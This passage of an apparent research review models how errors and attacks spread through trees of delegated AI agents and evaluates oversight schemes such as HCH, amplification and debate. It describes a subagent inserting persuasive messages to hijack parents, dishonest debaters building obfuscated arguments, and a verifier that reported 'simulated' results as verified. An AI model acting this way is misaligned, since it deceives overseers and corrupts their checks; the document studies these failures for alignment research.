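The benefit of depth depends on the strict assumption, which He acknowledges, that a single wrong item in the root's context counts as total failure. Suppose instead that each wrong item reduces the value of the result by some fraction. For N = 100 and ε = 0.02, two levels then beat a flat tree only if that fraction is above about 35%. One wrong figure among 100 might reduce the value of a legal filing that much, but probably not the value of a survey of water rules.

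The next table keeps the harsh rule and changes one other assumption at a time, again for N = 100 and an average error rate of 2%.

| Assumption | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He's model | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Summaries pass on wrong items as readily as correct ones | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Errors occur together: 20% of items are wrong in one run in ten, and none in the others | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
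| Only wrong items in the final answer count | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

In He's model, a summary of ten items has the same error rate as a single item, as if the intermediate agent removed its children's mistakes. If the agent keeps wrong items as often as correct ones, two levels still do better than a flat tree, but only because summaries drop wrong items along with correct ones. If any wrong item spoils the whole summary, as when a parent needs every result, depth gives no protection and a flat tree is best.

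The model by He also treats errors and losses as independent. If errors are concentrated in a few runs, most runs contain none, and a root that reads 100 items is almost as safe as one that reads 10. Errors are likely to be concentrated this way when the leaves share a source or a model. Losses can also be dependent, as when a summary drops a whole group of related findings. This doesn't change the average number of findings delivered, but it makes any one run less predictable.

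A flat tree also does better if a wrong item does harm only when the root includes it in its answer. But even if the root leaves it out, a wrong item could still cause new errors, as earlier mistakes did for some models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

The estimates of C and s come from one research agent with one set of tools, and the estimate of a comes almost entirely from one framework. The argument that each extra level adds less protection than the last is more secure than the recommendation of two or three levels.

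### Testing one level against two

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) compared depths directly, using a program that stores a long text outside the model's context and lets the model call copies of itself on parts of that text. Letting those copies make further calls lowered the score in three of four comparisons and left it unchanged in the fourth. With DeepSeek v3.2, accuracy at finding a phrase in a long text fell from 85% to 70%, and average time rose from 89 to 345 seconds. In one run with two levels of calls, the model was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

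Wang ran each condition once on 20 questions, so the fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. The losses are in the direction He's model predicts but well below 46%.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), however, gives a theoretical argument for depth. If the depth of nested calls can grow with the problem, they can solve problems that would otherwise need an exponentially larger context. If the depth is fixed, the paper proves that they can solve nothing that a single agent with a well-managed context couldn't.

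This doesn't contradict He's result, because the theorem is about which problems a model could solve in principle, not how often it makes mistakes. The theorem matters most for problems whose parts have long chains of subproblems of their own. Summarising 81 documents has no such structure, so depth is only a way to organise the reading.

### The trees people actually run

In He's logs of Claude Code and Codex, 7.8% of sessions used subagents, and none of them went beyond depth 1. When an agent delegated, it started exactly one subagent 74.5% of the time, and the average number started in parallel was 1.49. Most of this delegation therefore looks like a way to get a fresh context for one piece of work rather than to divide a task among many workers. Codex doesn't allow deeper trees by default, so their absence is only weak evidence that users found them unhelpful.

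Yield and protection of the root can't explain how rare delegation is. He's model implies that 70% of the sessions should have had at least two levels if only those two factors mattered. He then added the cost of tokens to the model. An agent rereads its context in every round, so each new finding costs more than the last, and total input grew as the number of rounds to the power 1.39. Subagents with short contexts are cheaper, so a tree can produce more findings for the same money. Above about 403 findings, two levels deliver more than one level at equal spending.

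The median session had 22 tool results in Claude Code and 40 in Codex, far below that number. Depending on which estimates He used, between 0.7% and 11.3% of sessions were large enough for delegation to be worthwhile. The observed 7.8% falls inside this range, but the range is too wide for this to be a strong test.

The agents also didn't seem to delegate because their context was filling up. He looked at each round before the first delegation and allowed for how long the session had run. Doubling the text from tools lowered the odds of delegating in that round by about 3%. Most delegation happened early in a session. Some of this may reflect differences between tasks, because sessions that ran long without delegating may have had nothing worth handing over.

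## Checks: how many errors must be caught, and where

The task and the context window limit how a developer can shape a tree, but a developer can also check what passes between agents. Suppose every link has a check with catch rate c, the probability that the check stops an error before it reaches the next node. A contaminated node then contaminates a given child only if the check misses the error and the child relies on it, so the reproduction number becomes

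m = bp(1 − c).

Downward spread dies out in even the deepest tree if this is below 1, which means

c > 1 − 1/(bp).

### The critical catch rate

With b = 3 and p = 0.5, the checks need to catch just over a third of errors. With b = 10 and p = 0.9, they need to catch 89%, because a contaminated node would otherwise contaminate nine children on average. If children accept everything they receive, the critical rate is 1 − 1/b, so the checks must miss fewer than one error in b.

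In the 121-node example, a catch rate of one third lowers the effective transmission probability from 0.5 to 1/3. A bad root then contaminates an average of 5 nodes, including itself, instead of 13.2, and its chance of contaminating at least one document reader falls from 78% to 39%. Raising the catch rate to 60% lowers these figures to 2.3 nodes and 8.8%. The critical rate doesn't apply to a coordinator with a single level of workers, because catching half of the errors there just halves the number of contaminated workers.

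The factor bp(1 − c) also determines how errors spread up the tree. If the root needs every result and each node errs 2% of the time, the root's report is wrong in 91% of runs. If checks on every link catch and repair two-thirds of wrong results, this falls to 9%. The factor is then exactly 1, so each level adds about 2 percentage points of risk instead of tripling the risk from the level below.

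### Near the root or near the leaves

Checking every link in the example takes 120 checks. A developer who can't run that many has to choose between checking a few links near the root, each with a large subtree below it, and checking many links near the leaves.

If the root is already bad, checks work better on the links near the root. With p = 0.5 and c = 2/3, three checks on the root's instructions cut the average number of contaminated readers by two thirds. 81 checks on the instructions to the readers cut it by the same amount, because an error has to cross both levels to reach a reader. But the three checks cut the chance that at least one reader is contaminated from 78% to 35%, while the 81 checks cut it only to 65%. The error has usually spread to several branches by the last level, so the checks there have to catch every copy to keep all the readers clean.

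The choice is less clear when any node can err, because a check on the root's instructions catches only the root's errors. The table assumes ε = 0.02 and perfect checks at one level only. Without checks, an average of 3.1 readers are contaminated for p = 0.5 and 7.8 for p = 1.

| Instructions checked | Checks | Bad readers avoided, p = 0.5 | Per 100 checks | Bad readers avoided, p = 1 | Per 100 checks |
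|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To continent agents | 3 | 0.09 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 50 |
| To country agents | 9 | 0.28 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 34 |
| To pollutant agents | 27 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 17 |
| To document readers | 81 | 1.47 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 7.6 |

Moving a check up one level lets it protect b times as many readers, but multiplies the chance that an error at that point reaches any one of them by about p. The value of the check therefore changes by a factor of roughly bp, minus some loss because it now misses errors that start below it. Checks clearly do more good near the root when bp is well above 1. When bp is below 1, most errors die out before they spread far, and a check does more good near the leaves.

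For reports going up, every surviving error must pass a check just below the root, but errors change form on the way and get harder to catch. Suppose checks in the drinking-water tree miss 22% of wrong reports from readers and 57% of those from continent agents, like the first and third checks in Singh and Pawar's chain. Suppose also that every wrong report spoils its parent's, and that each catch leads to a full repair. Checking all 81 readers' reports then raises the chance of a correct final report from 8.7% to 31%, and checking only the three continent reports does just as well. The readers' checks trigger an average of 1.3 repairs per run, each of one node's work, while the continent checks trigger 0.7, each of which may mean redoing the work of 40 nodes.

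Checks also take time, and the error keeps spreading in the meantime. *Information Spread with Error Correction* (Ben-Eliezer, Mossel and Sudan) models a yes-or-no fact that moves down a tree one level per round. Each node may mishear it, and in every later round the node re-reads its parent's version with a fixed probability. The region that has settled on the truth grows by that probability times one level per round. If the probability is one half, the settled region has reached about level 10 when the news reaches level 20, and in a branching tree almost all nodes that have heard the news lie below level 10. The paper proves that, early in the spread, most nodes that have heard the news hold versions nearly uncorrelated with the truth, even if mishearing is rare. Accuracy falls that far only over many levels, though. With 2% errors per link, about 92% of nodes four levels down would hear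 the right version without any re-reading.

### Blind spots and false alarms

The formula for m assumes that an error missed by one check may still be caught by the next. If the same model runs every check, it may miss the same error each time. If every check catches the same two thirds of errors and misses the rest (c = 2/3 again, with p = 0.5), a bad root contaminates 5.1 nodes on average, compared with 1.9 if the checks are independent. Its chance of contaminating a reader is 26% instead of 5%. In this case, the checks after the first level catch nothing, because any error that got past the first level will get past them too.

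Repeated checks with the same model also can't catch the errors that model always misses. If it always misses 15% of errors, checking every message ten times won't raise the catch rate above 85%, and a tree with b = 10 and p = 0.9 needs 89%.

A checker can also miss an error because of what it reads. In 44 of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a verifier approved something wrong. Sixteen of these runs began with a fabricated fact and sixteen with a bad decision. In another six, a handoff had corrupted the task, so a verifier given the corrupted version could confirm that the answer fitted it. A better model given the same version would probably have approved the answer too.

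Stricter checks raise more false alarms. Suppose 4 of the 120 instructions are wrong, and each check catches 80% of wrong instructions but also rejects 5% of correct ones. The checks will flag about three wrong instructions and six correct ones, so two alarms in three are false. If an agent redoes the flagged work, false alarms mainly waste time. If parents discard flagged reports, 19% of correct findings never reach the root, because each has to pass four checks. When most agents are sound, the checks may then do more harm than the errors.

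### When the tree keeps growing

Unlike a delegated tree, which ends with its task, a codebase or a scientific literature keeps growing, and each addition builds on earlier work that may be wrong. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) models this as a cumulative knowledge process, which starts with one correct node and adds one node at a time.

Each new node attaches to a parent that has not been exposed as false, chosen with probability proportional to one plus the parent's number of unexposed children. The new node makes an error of its own with probability ε. A node is false if it or any of its ancestors made an error, so errors always pass to descendants. With probability f, the new node then triggers a check that starts at that node and follows at most L links towards the root. If the check reaches a node that made its own error or was already exposed, it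 stops and exposes every node on the path as false.

The check exposes only that path. The bad node's other descendants still look sound and keep gaining children. Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2023) defend this assumption in *Combinative Cumulative Knowledge Processes* on the grounds that someone who finds a mistake in a paper may tell its author but won't track down everyone who relied on it.

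Let H(v, t) be the number of unexposed nodes at time t in the subtree of a node v that made an error. Errors are eliminated if, with probability 1, H(v, t) eventually falls to 0 and stays there for every such v. They survive if, with positive probability, H(v, t) stays above 0 forever for some such v. New errors keep arriving in either case, so elimination means that no single error has effects that last forever.

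Most of the exact results are for a simpler version in which the first node is wrong and no later node makes an error of its own. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues prove that:

- errors are eliminated if f ≥ 6/7 and L ≥ 5;
- errors survive if f ≤ 1/4, for any L from 2 upwards, even if checks go all the way to the root;
- errors survive if L = 2, for any f below 1.

Nobody has proved where the boundary lies between 1/4 and 6/7.

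### Why frequency and look-back both matter

Checks split the false nodes into separate pieces. Each piece is a connected group of unexposed nodes whose top node sits just below an exposed one. A check can remove the top node only if it reaches that exposed node, which with L = 2 happens only if the new node attaches directly to the top node. Removing the top node makes each of its other children the top of a new piece, so the check may increase the number of pieces.

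The elimination proof gives each node in a piece a weight, equal to one plus its number of unexposed children, doubled for every step below the top. Let Φ be the total weight of a piece, and let D be the same total without the doubling, which measures how strongly the piece attracts new nodes. When a new node joins the piece, it adds 3Φ/D on average if no check removes anything. A check that reaches the top deletes it and brings every remaining node at least one step closer to a top, which at least halves Φ. In a piece with L nodes or more, this happens with probability at least f(2L − 3)/D, since at least L − 1 nodes, joined by L − 2 links, are close enough to the top. The average change in Φ is therefore at most

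(Φ/D) × (3 − f(2L − 3)/2),

which isn't positive if f(2L − 3) ≥ 6. In smaller pieces every check reaches the top anyway, so looking further back doesn't help, and the proof needs f ≥ 6/7 for the weight to shrink. With f = 6/7, the condition for larger pieces gives L ≥ 5.

The survival proof uses a count of the pieces and the leaves in them. More than half the time, a new node attaches to a node that already has children, which adds a leaf. A check lowers the count by at most two. The count therefore grows on average by more than 1/2 − 2f, so its average growth is positive for f up to 1/4, whatever L is.

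Rare checks can still limit the damage if they look far enough back. If

f(2L − 3) ≥ 12,

then no connected group of hidden false nodes is likely to grow faster than about t^0.55, where t is the number of nodes added so far. For a million nodes, t^0.55 is about 2,000, though the theorem leaves out a constant factor. Checking half of all new nodes requires a look-back of 14 links, and checking one in ten requires 62. In both cases fL, the average number of links checked per new node, is 6 or 7. Halving the frequency and doubling the look-back leaves the amount of checking about the same. In the 121-node tree, a check from any reader reaches the root in four links, so only the frequency would be left to choose.

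When new nodes can err too, checks that are frequent and deep enough eliminate errors for any ε below 1. The expected share of false but unexposed nodes is then at most a constant times ε(1 − f), the rate at which unchecked errors enter, so inherited errors don't vastly outnumber new ones. Brandenberger and colleagues add that errors always survive if checks are rarer than errors (f < ε).

The simple version also allows for checks that sometimes miss. In the proof, a check that recognises a bad node with probability c has the same effect as a perfect check that runs with probability fc. The proof of elimination requires fc ≥ 6/7, so c must be at least about 86% even if every new node triggers a check. This condition is sufficient for elimination but may not be necessary. It is much stricter than the critical rate for the drinking-water tree, partly because the growing tree keeps giving a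 hidden error new chances to spread.

### Results that depend on several earlier ones

Most papers and programs build on more than one earlier piece of work. In the version by Brandenberger and colleagues, each new node has M parents and is false if any of them is. A check now searches all ancestors within L links instead of walking up one path. (Debate, a checking method from AI alignment, also follows a single path through a tree of claims.)

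When nodes have more parents, checks don't need to look back as far. In the simple version, checks eliminate errors with two parents if L = 3 and f is at least 0.79, and with four parents if L = 2 and f is at least 7/8. A false node is one link further from the nearest detectable fault than whichever of its parents is closest to one, so extra parents tend to bring faults within range of a check.

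Some of this gain comes from extra work, because f here applies to each parent separately, so a node with four parents may run four searches. These checks can also detect a node with an exposed parent without stepping up to that parent, which saves one link. The paper says its results hold without this shortcut, but the current proof for a single parent needs L ≥ 5, whereas Brandenberger and colleagues quote 4, so the shortcut may matter.

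The simple version also leaves out the main drawback of having more parents, which is that in a mostly sound body of work, each parent is another way to inherit an error. The simple version starts with everything false, so an extra parent can't make a node any worse. For the version with new errors, the proof of elimination covers any number of parents, but it uses the conditions for the worst case, one parent. How M changes the real boundary is an open question.

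### Can the leaves reveal a bad root?

A developer who finds wrong answers among the document readers may want to know whether the root caused them. Probabilists study a related problem called broadcasting on trees. A coin toss sets the root to yes or no. Each child copies its parent's value, but every link has the same probability of flipping it. An observer sees only the leaves and has to guess the root's value.

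Let θ, the downward counterpart of message fidelity, be the correlation kept per link, which is 1 minus twice the flip probability. If a quarter of messages flip, θ is 0.5. Equivalently, each child copies its parent faithfully with probability θ and otherwise picks its state by a fair coin toss. Faithful copies therefore spread down the tree just as contamination does, with θ in place of p. For b = 3 and θ = 0.5, bθ is 1.5, and the root's state reaches at least one leaf by unbroken copying in 78% of four-level trees.

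For the leaves to reveal the root in a deep tree, they have to meet a stricter requirement, the Kesten–Stigum condition:

bθ² > 1.

The square in bθ² comes from comparing the leaves' average total score with its random variation. If each yes scores +1 and each no scores −1, and the root holds a yes, a leaf's average score is θ^d, so the b^d leaves total (bθ)^d on average. The random variation in that total is at least about b^(d/2), the square root of the number of leaves. The ratio of the average total to b^(d/2) is (bθ²)^(d/2), which shrinks with depth if bθ² is below 1.

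With b = 3 and θ = 0.5, bθ² is 0.75, so the leaves don't reveal the root's state, although the root influences them. Every coin toss is also copied downwards, so a group of leaves that agree may all descend from a toss at level 1 or 2, and the observer can't tell that toss from the root's original state. For the leaves to reveal the root's state when b = 3, the flip probability has to be below 21%, which is also Evans and Schulman's general limit for circuits with three-input parts.

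In shallow trees, the information fades gradually. For θ = 0.5, the correlation between the leaves' total and the root's state is 0.37 at depth 4, 0.14 at depth 10 and 0.03 at depth 20. For θ = 0.7, where bθ² is 1.47, the correlation is 0.73 at depth 4 and stays near 0.69 in deeper trees.

The threshold is exact for yes-or-no states with symmetric noise, where a yes flips as often as a no. Below it, no method of guessing beats chance in a very deep tree, according to *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees* (Huang and Mossel, 2025). For some other kinds of noise, including symmetric noise with five or more states, the leaves can reveal the root even below the threshold, but counting them isn't enough. The paper proves that a method which adds up evidence from limited groups of leaves must fail there, even if the groups grow as a small power of the number of leaves. Belief propagation,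 which computes the probabilities level by level from the leaves to the root, can succeed, but it requires knowing which leaves share which ancestors.

If each node can have several parents and adopts the majority of their messages, there is again a noise threshold. *Broadcasting in Random Recursive Dags* (Briend, Devroye and Lugosi, 2025) locates it for networks that grow at random from several roots. A majority vote among all nodes identifies the majority among the roots more often than chance when noise is below the threshold, but not above it.

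Errors in agent trees are far from symmetric. With ε = 0.02 and p = 0.5, a child is contaminated 51% of the time if its parent is contaminated, but only 2% of the time if its parent is sound. This asymmetry can help identify a bad root. If only the root could err, a single wrong reader would prove that it had. When any node can err, a bad root leads to 7.7 wrong readers on average and a sound root to 3.0. But the average is about 6 when the root is sound and exactly one continent agent is bad, and this case is almost three times as likely as a bad root. A developer would learn more from where the wrong readers are than from how many there are, because a bad continent agent concentrates them under one continent.

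### Tracing errors through logs

Agent systems usually keep logs, so a developer can trace an error back instead of guessing its origin from the leaves' outputs. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the AI model Claude read each of the 95 failed runs in full and recorded where the error entered, where agents reused it and whether anything flagged it. The median distance from origin to symptom was five recorded hops, with a range of two to eight. In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run.

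If each of five hops had an independent check that caught 45% of errors, the checks would stop 95% of errors. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, like the verifier that noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

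An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by replanning or retrying, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or state, and only four removed part of it. A typical replan changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the agent repeated the same loop in another form. The catch rate in the formula for m should therefore count only errors that are repaired. If a check detects 60% of errors and half of those are repaired, the catch rate is 30%, just below the critical rate for the drinking-water tree.

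These figures can't serve as estimates of c, because the study looked only at failed runs. A run in which an agent catches and fixes an error will often succeed, and so be left out of the sample. The annotations also lack a human check of agreement. In 59% of the 88 runs, the origin was within one step of the mistake that human annotators had marked as decisive. It was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11.

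An error can be hard to undo even when its origin is known. By the study's estimate, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated the error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, though nobody has rerun the tasks with such a judge in place.

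Some failures began outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator, the agent in charge, and stopped the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of those 25 failures, most often the web-browsing agent.

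## Trees of delegated questions in alignment proposals

A check helps only if someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which gets harder when AI systems take on questions that no person could answer alone. Several proposals in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) split such a question until each piece is small enough for a person, or a model that imitates one, to answer well. The pieces form a tree, and the final answer is trustworthy only if errors in a few pieces don't make it wrong.

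### Factored cognition and HCH

This approach is called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from up to 100 assistants, who are fast copies of that person and have 15 minutes each. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants too. The 10,101 people in this tree would do about 2,500 hours of work, although most of them would never see the original question. Developers could train a model to imitate how people do these small tasks, then apply it repeatedly.

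Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes the limiting case. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Consulting it is like consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", and considered it the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

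Training can approximate an infinite tree, which nobody can build. Developers train a model to imitate a person who has help from copies of an earlier model, replace those copies with copies of the new model, and repeat. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree that the model imitates.

The definition works only if the questions get smaller. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged, nobody ever answers it. An endless tree may also have more than one consistent set of answers. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into returning it. If every copy returns it, every copy satisfies the definition. In a finite tree, contamination must start with some node's own error, but in an endless one it could be present at every level without having started anywhere. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't exclude bad solutions,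 so designers would have to rule them out.

A bad node can harm such a tree in two ways. It can return a wrong answer that its parent accepts, such as when an agent reading a document misreads a table. It can also return a message that changes how its parent behaves. For example, an agent far down the tree might ignore its question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a compelling argument for passing the message on.

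Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it is honest and cooperative towards whoever is asking, and he calls a series of messages that ends this cooperation an attack. A wrong figure may be left out of a summary because nobody needs it, but an attack can include reasons to repeat it. An attack can also spread back down the tree, because a parent persuaded by it may write new instructions for its other children.

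### A billion days of work

The commenter who suggested the universal answer also asked Christiano what a ten-level tree could achieve if each person had one day and ten sub-questions. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers to information, though he said most people were less optimistic. The tree has 1 + 10 + … + 10^9 nodes, or about 1.1 billion days (three million years) of work.

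In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In the ten-level tree, about 1,100 copies of him would feel that urge. Even if each copy were a thousand times more reliable, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would feel it. The number of calls grows as b^d, where b is the branching factor and d is the depth, so a rare failure is almost certain to happen somewhere in a large enough tree.

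A failure reaches the final answer only if every parent above it passes it on. Suppose that each node fails by itself one time in a million, and that each bad answer spoils its parent's with probability p. The chance of a bad answer at the root is then about one in 100,000 for p = 0.1, 0.1% for p = 0.2 and 88% for p = 0.5. The chances differ this much because errors multiply by bp from one level to the next, where b is the branching factor, and bp is 1 for p = 0.1 and 5 for p = 0.5.

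### Reliability amplification

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives an example of this growth in its textbook. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time and a task needs ten of its decisions to go right, the task fails 9.6% of the time. A larger task that needed ten such tasks to succeed would fail 63% of the time.

Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016 to reverse this. He assumes that each agent is drawn at random. With probability 1 − ε the agent behaves well on every input, and with probability ε it is an adversary, so the risk depends on which agent is drawn and not on the question.

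The procedure draws three agents, lets them talk, and asks each to propose an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the one with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random. Two or more adversaries will usually get their way, but the chance of drawing that many is only about 3ε². The chance of drawing exactly one is about 3ε. If s is the probability that a lone adversary's proposal wins, the group fails with probability of roughly

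3sε + 3ε².

If the sound agents can't tell good proposals from bad ones, s is 1/3 and the group is no more reliable than a single agent. With ε = 1%, the group's failure rate falls to about 0.3% if s is 0.1, and to 0.03% if s is 0, meaning a lone adversary never wins.

Adding the next level of the tree raises the failure rate again. Suppose a group of three makes each of the ten decisions in CeSIA's example. If lone adversaries never win, the whole task fails with probability of about 30ε², which is below ε when ε is less than 1/30. Starting from 1%, the rate falls to 0.3%, and each further level built the same way lowers it again. If s is 0.1, however, voting reduces a small ε to 0.3ε, and ten decisions raise it to 3ε. The developer would then need a second round of voting, in which groups of three replace single agents, to bring the total down to 0.9ε.

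Voting also leaves agents less time to think, because they have to argue about the other proposals. The scheme makes progress only if each new level adds more ability than the extra voting takes away. Christiano thought this quite plausible but far from certain.

Sound agents must also be able to agree. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If agents with good answers can't recognise other good answers, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%. Agreement is harder in a long task, where three sound agents may have three different plans. Choosing one agent's first step commits the group to that agent's plan, and the others may be unable to continue it if that agent later fails. The agents would need to agree on a plan that any of them could continue.

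The adversary can't be much cleverer than the other agents either. A much cleverer one might persuade them to take a bad action. Even if it couldn't, it could vote for whichever of their proposals had a flaw they hadn't noticed.

### When every copy fails on the same question

The assumption of random draws is hard to defend for copies of one person or model. If a question misleads most copies, voting makes the wrong answer more likely, as in the earlier example of a misleading question put to every leaf. Similarly, Dung and Mai argue that the benefit of layering AI safety techniques depends on how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated.

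Christiano accepts this objection. He writes that if an argument corrupts him, showing it to ten copies of himself would just produce ten corrupted copies. He treats this as a separate problem, security amplification, which means making a group harder to attack than any of its members. His approach is to break a question into pieces so simple that none could carry an attack.

To define "simple", he imagines a random process for producing questions and lets µ(Q) be the probability that it produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so questions that the process rarely produces are complex. Half of the time, the process first produces a larger question and then picks one of the N sub-questions that come up in answering it. For any sub-question Q′, this gives

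µ(Q′) ≥ (total probability of the larger questions that lead to Q′)/(2N).

If a parent question accounts for less than 1/(2N) of that total, the sub-question is more probable than its parent and therefore simpler. With N = 16, the parent has to be one of more than 32 equally likely candidates, so the sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about the parent. Asking when an event happened usually meets this condition, because many larger questions could lead to the same sub-question. Christiano says this can't be the right definition and expects someone to find a better one.

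The simplest questions still have to be safe. Christiano suggests having a dedicated team search for attacks, and says he would feel fairly safe assuming that 10^8 random questions contained no attacks, but not 10^30. A team that tested 10^8 random questions and found no attacks could be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 10^8 were attacks. If the questions in the ten-level tree resembled those in the test, the tree could still contain about 33 attacks.

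Breaking questions down also makes the tree less capable. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, translations get worse, and after enough rounds the tree may be able to do no more than recommend a dictionary. Christiano has since said that the specific procedure he had in mind can't work on its own, though he still finds the general approach plausible.

### Selection for persuasive answers

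Critics of HCH also object that a large tree selects for persuasive messages even if everyone in it means well. Each parent passes on the points from its children that it finds most convincing, whether or not they are true. After many levels, the messages that reach the root may be the most persuasive of an enormous number of candidates.

An average transmission probability can hide this. Suppose 1% of the leaves in the ten-level tree make an ordinary error that each parent passes on with probability 0.05, and one leaf in a million produces a persuasive falsehood that each parent passes on with probability 0.9. An error has to get through nine links to reach the root, so the expected number that reach it is 0.00002 from the ten million ordinary errors and 387 from the thousand persuasive ones. The average p across all errors is just over 0.05, which gives a reassuring m of about 0.5. Parents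 also can't repeat everything they receive, so not all 387 would get through, and those that did would probably be more persuasive than the rest.

Christiano says that corrigible agents could form a group that isn't corrigible, and lists selection among patterns that spread through the group as one way this could happen. He thinks this problem can probably be solved by amplifying the reliability and security of whole groups, but says the tools to analyse it are missing.

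Defenders of HCH reply that comparisons with human bureaucracies are too pessimistic, because copies of one careful person have no office politics. The copies could spend most of their effort on checking, with several teams working on the whole question and criticising one another. Such a procedure would also be easier to design than in a human organisation, since every node is the same model and needs to learn it only once. Opponents answer that a parent who can't tell an expert from a convincing impostor also can't tell which team's criticism to believe, and that asking another copy doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

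Experiments haven't settled the dispute. Ought had people solve programming puzzles in relay, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes for the next. According to a second-hand account from a participant, the notes were mostly useless, people repeated each other's work, and eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the puzzle alone. This is evidence that people find it hard to divide such problems, but it is weak evidence about persuasive falsehoods. The relay was also a chain rather than a tree, and at least one defender of HCH had predicted that so little time per person would make the harder puzzles nearly impossible.

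Letting the agents run experiments on many of the sub-questions would probably help, because experiments can test a false answer regardless of how convincing it sounds.

### Debate follows one path

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who examines only a small part of the tree of questions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, alignment researcher Beth Barnes related this to HCH's tree and described debate as a fairly efficient way to give an overseer access to what a model knows.

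In an idealised version, the first debater gives an answer and a few claims that support it. One of these claims is that the others together imply the answer, so the opponent can challenge the reasoning as well as the facts. The opponent picks one claim, the first debater supports it with further claims, and this continues until the judge can check a claim directly. The first debater wins if the judge confirms that claim, and otherwise the opponent wins.

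With ten claims per step and nine steps, the full argument has a billion leaves. The debate takes nine challenges and one final check, and even a judge who read every claim along the way would read only 90. With b claims per step and d steps, the work grows with d instead of b^d.

This works because a false answer needs at least one false claim to support it, and that claim needs another, down to a leaf. An opponent who can spot a false claim at every step will lead the judge to a false leaf. But if the opponent challenges a true claim, the first debater can defend it honestly and win. Errors therefore compound over the opponent's choices instead of over the tree's many nodes. An opponent who picks correctly 90% of the time at each step gets through all nine steps only 39% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, the opponent must be right 98.8% of the time at each step.

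An honest first debater needs every leaf to be a claim that the judge can check, including claims about whether a conclusion follows, because the opponent will look for the one that is hardest to verify. A debate contains only one final check, so random slips by the judge matter much less than in a tree of a billion checks. But if one leaf in a million confuses the judge, a full argument with a billion leaves contains a thousand such leaves, and a capable opponent may find one. Debate therefore needs a judge who is reliable on the worst leaf a debater can find, which is a much stricter requirement than being reliable on average.

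### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a more serious difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a flawed argument so large that neither side can find the flaw, even though both know it exists.

For example, suppose two debaters are arguing about whether a 600-digit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two primes of about equal size. A standard test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The judge doesn't understand this test and can only check whether one number divides another. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Only one of these ten claims about the ranges is false.

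The opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten again, and this repeats for about 300 steps until a single possible factor is left. The opponent's chance of ending at the right one is about one in 10^300. At almost any other leaf, the judge will find no factor and declare the dishonest debater the winner, although neither debater could locate the flaw.

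The judge can't solve this by accepting the opponent's word that there is a flaw somewhere. If the number really were prime, an honest debater could make the same argument and a dishonest opponent could still claim it had a flaw. A rule that rejects large arguments would also reject sound ones.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different game, prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each of them is true, instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of these claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the game continues with that claim.

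In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover doesn't know where the factor is either, it can't pick a range for which 90% is predictably wrong. The ten estimates also fall well short of establishing that no range contains a factor, because if the claims were independent, all ten would be true only 35% of the time. The estimator can therefore cast doubt on the conclusion without knowing which claim is false.

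Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest player can succeed in this game without much more computing power than its opponent. For true claims, the proof assumes stability, meaning that the prover has an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the estimated probabilities.

Suppose a true conclusion depends on a billion steps all being right. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9999999% instead of 100%, the estimated chance that they are all right falls from 100% to 37%. The prover can hardly show that any single estimate is off by so little. A tree in which each parent needs every child's result has the same weakness. A stable argument has to stop small doubts from growing on the way up, for instance by supporting important claims in several independent ways.

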